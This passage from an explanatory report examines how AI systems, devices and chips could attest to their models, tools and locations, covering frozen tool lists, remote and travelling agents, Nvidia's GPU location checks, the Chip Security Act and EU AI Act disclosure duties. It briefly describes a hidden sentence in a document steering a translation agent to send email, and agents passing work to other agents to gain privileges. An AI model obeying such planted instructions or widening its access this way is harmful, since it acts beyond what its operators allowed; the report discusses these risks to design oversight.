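| Tool list | The agent can't use other tools, if software outside the model enforces the list | What the agent can achieve by combining the permitted tools |
| System prompt | The agent starts with instructions that someone has reviewed | Instructions that arrive later in documents and messages |
| Memory | Every task starts from the same known state | A user can paste in the results of earlier tasks |
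| Computing time | No single task can exceed the limit | A user can divide a large job into many tasks |

Reviewing a prompt may be much harder than hashing it. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2's system prompt is 950,000 characters long, longer than most novels. A hash shows that the text has not changed since the review, but not that the reviewer understood its effects.

Freezing the configuration would make test results more relevant. If a laboratory tested Kimi K3 with Python at maximum effort, and the operator's report showed the same weights, tools and settings, the receiver would know that the 41.0% score, not the 23.0% score, applied to that service. The score would still be only a minimum for what the system can do.

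A service with ten optional tools and five effort levels has 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120 configurations, even with a single prompt. This is the patch problem that Haldar and colleagues described. No laboratory could test every combination thoroughly, so the operator would have to offer only a few configurations and arrange new tests whenever it changed one.

### Access and skill

A frozen tool list restores a limit much like the thermostat's lack of a microphone. If the translation agent has no email tool, the hidden sentence in the contract can't make it send an email. This limit on *access* holds even if the model is very capable and an attacker fully controls what it tries to do, and relying on it doesn't require understanding the weights.

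How much the list limits an agent depends on the tools it includes. A tool that can email one fixed address allows very little, whereas a web browser or a tool that runs any program allows a great deal, so a list containing either has the same weakness as a usage description for a laptop. An agent may also be able to pass work to other agents, which Kurtz and Krawiecka identify as a way to gain privileges. The list then has to cover the other agents' tools too, or the translation agent could ask one of them to send the email.

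A tool list does not limit *skill*, meaning how well the model can reason, write or plan, because removing tools does not remove what the model has learned. An agent without tools still returns text, which is enough for some dangerous tasks. For example, the help with weapons that Anthropic describes in its system card could consist entirely of written advice for a person to carry out. Anthropic relies on safeguards to block such answers in the public version.

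Checking that the operator runs the declared model does not establish what that model can do either. Zhou suggests that, without suitable hardware, a verifier could rerun recorded requests and compare the answers. This works better for some models than others, since the consistency of their answers varied 5.8-fold across nine models from seven providers. Even a perfect match would only confirm which model had answered.

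Users can also supply tools that the operator has left out. If Kimi K3 ran on a server without Python, a user could ask it to write a program to help answer a question about an image, run the program on their own computer and paste the result into the next message. The server's signed report would correctly show that the system had no Python tool, but the user would still get much of the benefit of one.

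## Where would an AI system's beacon sit, and who would receive it?

PAISA's announcements are for people near a device, because those are the people the device can sense or act on. The people affected by an AI system may be in the same room as its hardware or on another continent, and the program they are dealing with may have run on a different computer an hour ago. The beacon's position determines which of these people can receive its announcements and how much of the system it can describe.

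### A robot, speaker or pair of glasses with its own model

A pair of glasses with a camera, a microphone and a small language model that runs locally could announce itself much as a thermostat would. The manifest would list the camera and microphone, and the message would report whether the program and the model's weights match the registered hashes. Anyone within Bluetooth range would learn that the glasses can film them. A household robot's manifest would also list its wheels and arms.

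The engineering is harder than for a thermostat. Both prototypes run on microcontrollers, which are too small for a language model. Arm makes another version of TrustZone for larger processors, such as those in smartphones. Bagayatkar and colleagues note that it has the same security goals but uses different techniques, so PAISA's software would need adapting. Hashing would also take longer. At the prototype board's speed, hashing 4 gigabytes of weights would take about a minute, so the glasses might check the weights only when they load them.

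The announcement would list the device's parts but not the model's skills. A bystander who sees "camera" on the list can't tell whether the model can recognise faces or read a document across the table. The maker could also list the functions it had tested, but the model might be able to do more. Only the list of parts could rule out an ability, such as opening a drawer if a robot has no arms.

Local models are also hard to supervise from outside. Many of the controls in Ansari's *Beyond Training* work through a commercial provider, and a local model has no provider between it and its user. He therefore treats local use as a gap in the taxonomy's coverage.

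### A device that passes requests to a remote model

Many devices send audio or images to a larger model elsewhere. Even without AI, many connected devices, perhaps most, already have a counterpart in the cloud that stores and processes their data, according to Bagayatkar and colleagues. A PAISA announcement from such a device covers only the device itself, not the remote model or cloud service.

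A smart speaker in a rented flat might announce to visitors that it has a microphone and that its registered program is in place. If the provider then replaces the remote model with one that can identify people by their voices, nothing on the speaker changes, so its announcement still links to the same manifest and reports that the software check passed.

The provider's server could attest to its own model, but this would help the speaker's owner more than the visitor. The speaker connects to the server and could check the attestation before sending any audio, as Apple's devices do with Private Cloud Compute. The visitor's phone is not part of that connection, so if it asked the provider for a report, the reply might come from a server that has never handled audio from this flat. The visitor could get only indirect evidence: the speaker's program has passed its check, and the manufacturer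 says this program sends audio only to servers it has verified.

### A server in a data centre

A server could report the facts that hardware can already sign, such as which weights it loaded and which test was run on them. A radio broadcast would reach only the technicians in the building, but the customers, auditors and regulators who need the report can get it over the internet.

A large service spreads its requests over many machines, so a customer who checks a report from one learns nothing directly about the others. These reports also leave out systems that a developer uses only internally, which is a bigger omission because those systems have no outside customers who could ask for a report.

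### An agent that moves between hosts

Suppose a company's purchasing agent starts on the company's server, continues on a rented cloud machine while it compares suppliers, and finishes on an employee's laptop. The suppliers' websites and agents are the natural recipients of its announcement, since the suppliers would want to know who runs the agent, which model it uses and what it may buy.

A PAISA device keeps its private key on a single chip, but an AI agent that moves between machines can't. If the key stays on the first machine, the agent needs a new key on each machine it moves to, and someone has to certify that the new key belongs to the same agent. If the key moves with the agent, anyone who copies the agent may copy the key too, and a signature no longer shows which machine produced it.

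Each host can attest only to itself, and only while the agent is running on it. If the agent moves to a laptop without a trusted execution environment (TEE), the evidence stops there. Even an unbroken series of reports might not cover the agent's memory, so a supplier might not know which instructions the agent had picked up on an earlier host.

### Why a reply or a log suits these systems better than radio

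Radio doesn't reach the people who deal with remote models, servers and travelling agents. But these people already exchange messages with the system over the internet, so they can send a nonce and get a signed reply. A service can switch models between requests, so a report broadcast ten seconds earlier might describe the wrong model.

A reply helps only people who know which system to ask. A *public log*, a list that lets an operator add entries but not remove them without anyone noticing, also reaches people who never contact the system, such as journalists. Because everyone reads the same entry, the operator has a harder time giving customers one account and a regulator another. Logs work well for facts that change slowly, such as a model's hash and its test results, but much less well for telling users which model is answering them now.

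A log has no equivalent of PAISA's protected timer, so its operator can stop adding entries. Readers would notice only if they expected them on a fixed schedule.

Radio is still useful for the smart speaker because a visitor who doesn't know the speaker exists has no address to send a question to.

### Proposals for AI chips

Most proposals to make AI hardware report on itself come from work on export controls and treaties, so the intended recipients are governments. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how states could check the uses of AI chips that other states report and look for unreported ones. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, which excludes a company running one model on one server.

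The table below compares their main on-chip proposal with four mechanisms from Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy of hardware-level governance. Ansari rates a mechanism "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | What it would report | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Workload certificates | Which code and data produced a model, which model produced an output, and test results | A limited open-source version exists, but a version that covers every job is only an outline |
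| Attestation of workloads to a regulator | For example, that a certain test ran, or that training stayed below a limit | Requires research and development |
| Compute meter on the chip | The number of operations performed | Requires research and development |
| Chip registry | Each chip's identity and history, from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location from signal delay | How far the chip can be from known servers | Near-term in software, but tamper-resistant hardware requires research |

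Workload certificates come closest to PAISA. Prototypes can already sign statements about training and testing, but only when the operator runs the prototype. Baker and colleagues want a chip that can't run a job without producing a certificate. If nobody can switch off the chip's secure boot, and it accepts only system software that records every job, the operator can't skip or delete a certificate, just as malware can't withhold a PAISA announcement.

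A licence could add pressure to supply the certificates. In one version, the chip slows itself down unless it regularly receives a signed confirmation, which the verifier issues only after seeing the certificates. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a GPU with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance.

Certificates face two large obstacles. An operator might disguise a model's weights as other data, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an open problem. They also doubt that current chips' security features would withstand a determined state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. Replacing 4 million GPUs at $30,000 each because of a flaw would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that monitor the chips' network traffic or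 power use, some of which could be added to existing machines.

Compute meters are even further away. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread, a total of five and a half to eight years.

None of these mechanisms reports capabilities as PAISA does, by listing a device's sensors and actuators. A registry records that a chip exists, a meter measures how much it has computed, and a location check shows roughly where it is. A workload certificate can include a test score, but it has no equivalent of PAISA's list. Baker and colleagues say that verifying most rules involves identifying the models, data and code so that someone can then run the necessary tests on them.

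### Chips that report their location

Location reports are closest to widespread use. A server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable challenge and times the signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the chip's distance d from the server is at most

d ≤ c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the time for the round trip. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 ms, it must be within 1,500 kilometres. It therefore can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Relaying the challenge only adds delay, which makes the chip seem further away, although an operator who had extracted the key could answer from a closer machine. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

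The same method would need far greater precision to help a hotel guest. A signal takes about 67 billionths of a second to travel ten metres and back, far less than a PAISA device needs to sign a message.

Nvidia already has software for this purpose, now called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced as an optional service for monitoring GPU health. The customer installs a small program on each machine. According to Nvidia, the GPU signs measurements of itself, and the program sends them to Nvidia's verification service. The service compares them with the expected values for the GPU's firmware and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This signed check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200.

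On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for *neoclouds* (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The records support audits by the US Commerce Department (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 2026). Location estimates come from data about the servers and from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date, and the research centre CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but perhaps not Singapore from the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor.

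The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, so the software covers the equivalent of about 2.5% of that year's shipments. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also plans to continue checking customers' sites after delivery. These visits matter because the monitoring program is ordinary software that an administrator could presumably stop. Nvidia should notice that the chips have stopped reporting if it knows which ones the customer bought, but it would then have to find them.

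The US Chip Security Act could legally require location checks. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the drafted bill would allow these checks to be done through facility inspections, company statements, or a signal from the chip itself. Only the signal resembles a beacon. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking.

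The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026, but was not yet law. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval that congressional leaders needed to attach the act and two other bills, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Faisal describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so exporters might be able to comply without any signal from the chip.

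### Who would sign the description

In PAISA, the manufacturer builds the device, registers its software, writes the manifest and signs every update. AI systems rarely have a single party that does all of this. A hospital assistant that drafts letters to patients, for example, might involve five parties: Nvidia made the GPU, Moonshot trained the model and published its weights, a software firm trained it further on medical letters, a cloud company runs the servers, and the hospital wrote the prompt and connected the patient records.

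| Party | What it knows at first hand | What makes its statement out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | That a key belongs to a genuine chip | A leaked key or a newly discovered flaw |
| Model developer | The hash of the original weights and its own test results | A new version, or further training by someone else |
| Software firm | The hash of the altered weights and any new tests | Another round of training |
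| Cloud company | Which machine runs the model, and where | A move to another machine |
| Hospital | The prompt, the tools and the settings | Any change to them |

Each party could sign its own row, but the assistant's capabilities depend on all the rows together. Moonshot can't describe the combination, and may not know that the hospital uses its model. The hospital knows the most about the finished system, but it would be describing itself. Ansari's *Beyond Training* treats a deployer who lies about which model is running and someone who retrains a model after its release as separate threats. A single signature from the original developer would not protect against either.

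A chip's maker normally decides which system software secure boot accepts, but Baker and colleagues suggest that changing the keys could give a verifier this authority instead. A regulator could then approve the software that produces the reports, but it wouldn't learn what the model can do. If the chips also needed a licence to run, the regulator could stop them, so Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any such step.

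Updates make the problem worse. If the hospital changes its prompt every week, a program can hash and sign each new version in seconds, but a description based on tests would need 52 rounds of testing a year. If each round took three days, the testers would spend 156 days a year on one assistant. The results wouldn't carry over to the next hospital either, because it will have a different prompt and different tools.

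### Whose privacy?

An announcement protects bystanders by revealing something about the device's owner. Bagayatkar and colleagues therefore exclude personal medical devices such as insulin pumps, but they don't say where to draw the line for other devices. A hearing aid with a local speech model would be a difficult case because it is a medical device whose microphone picks up other people's conversations.

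Every PAISA message from a device contains the same link to its manifest, so anyone with receivers around a city could use the link to follow a person wearing smart glasses. This does little harm for a thermostat on a wall. DB-PAISA devices send fewer messages, but they can still be tracked because they answer anyone who sends a request.

Logs and signed replies create different risks. A log of model hashes reveals nothing about users, but a public record of each computer that a purchasing agent visited could show competitors which suppliers its company was considering. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs. A regulator may need to know which model answered a request, but rarely needs to read the request itself.

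### What the law already requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most relevant disclosure duties. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and divides the duties between *providers*, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and *deployers*, who use it professionally:

- Providers must make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know that it is one, unless this is obvious.
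- Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. An agreement to amend the act, reached in May 2026, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.
- Deployers must inform people exposed to a system that recognises emotions or sorts people into categories by biometric data.
- Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text published to inform the public, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

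The duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition is the most similar to PAISA, because it covers people who never chose to use the system. A shop whose robot reads customers' emotions has to tell them. However, the act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so a private individual whose glasses did the same thing wouldn't have this duty. Data protection law may fill part of the gap. Bagayatkar and colleagues argue that connected devices should fall under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

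Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell the public what a system can do. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models documentation about their capabilities and limitations. Some open-source models are exempt. In the hospital example, the software firm could receive this documentation without any patient seeing it.

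Article 50 also doesn't require a hardware signature. A notice at the shop's entrance could be enough, and a customer would have no technical way to check whether the notice was accurate or whether a shop without one had such a robot.
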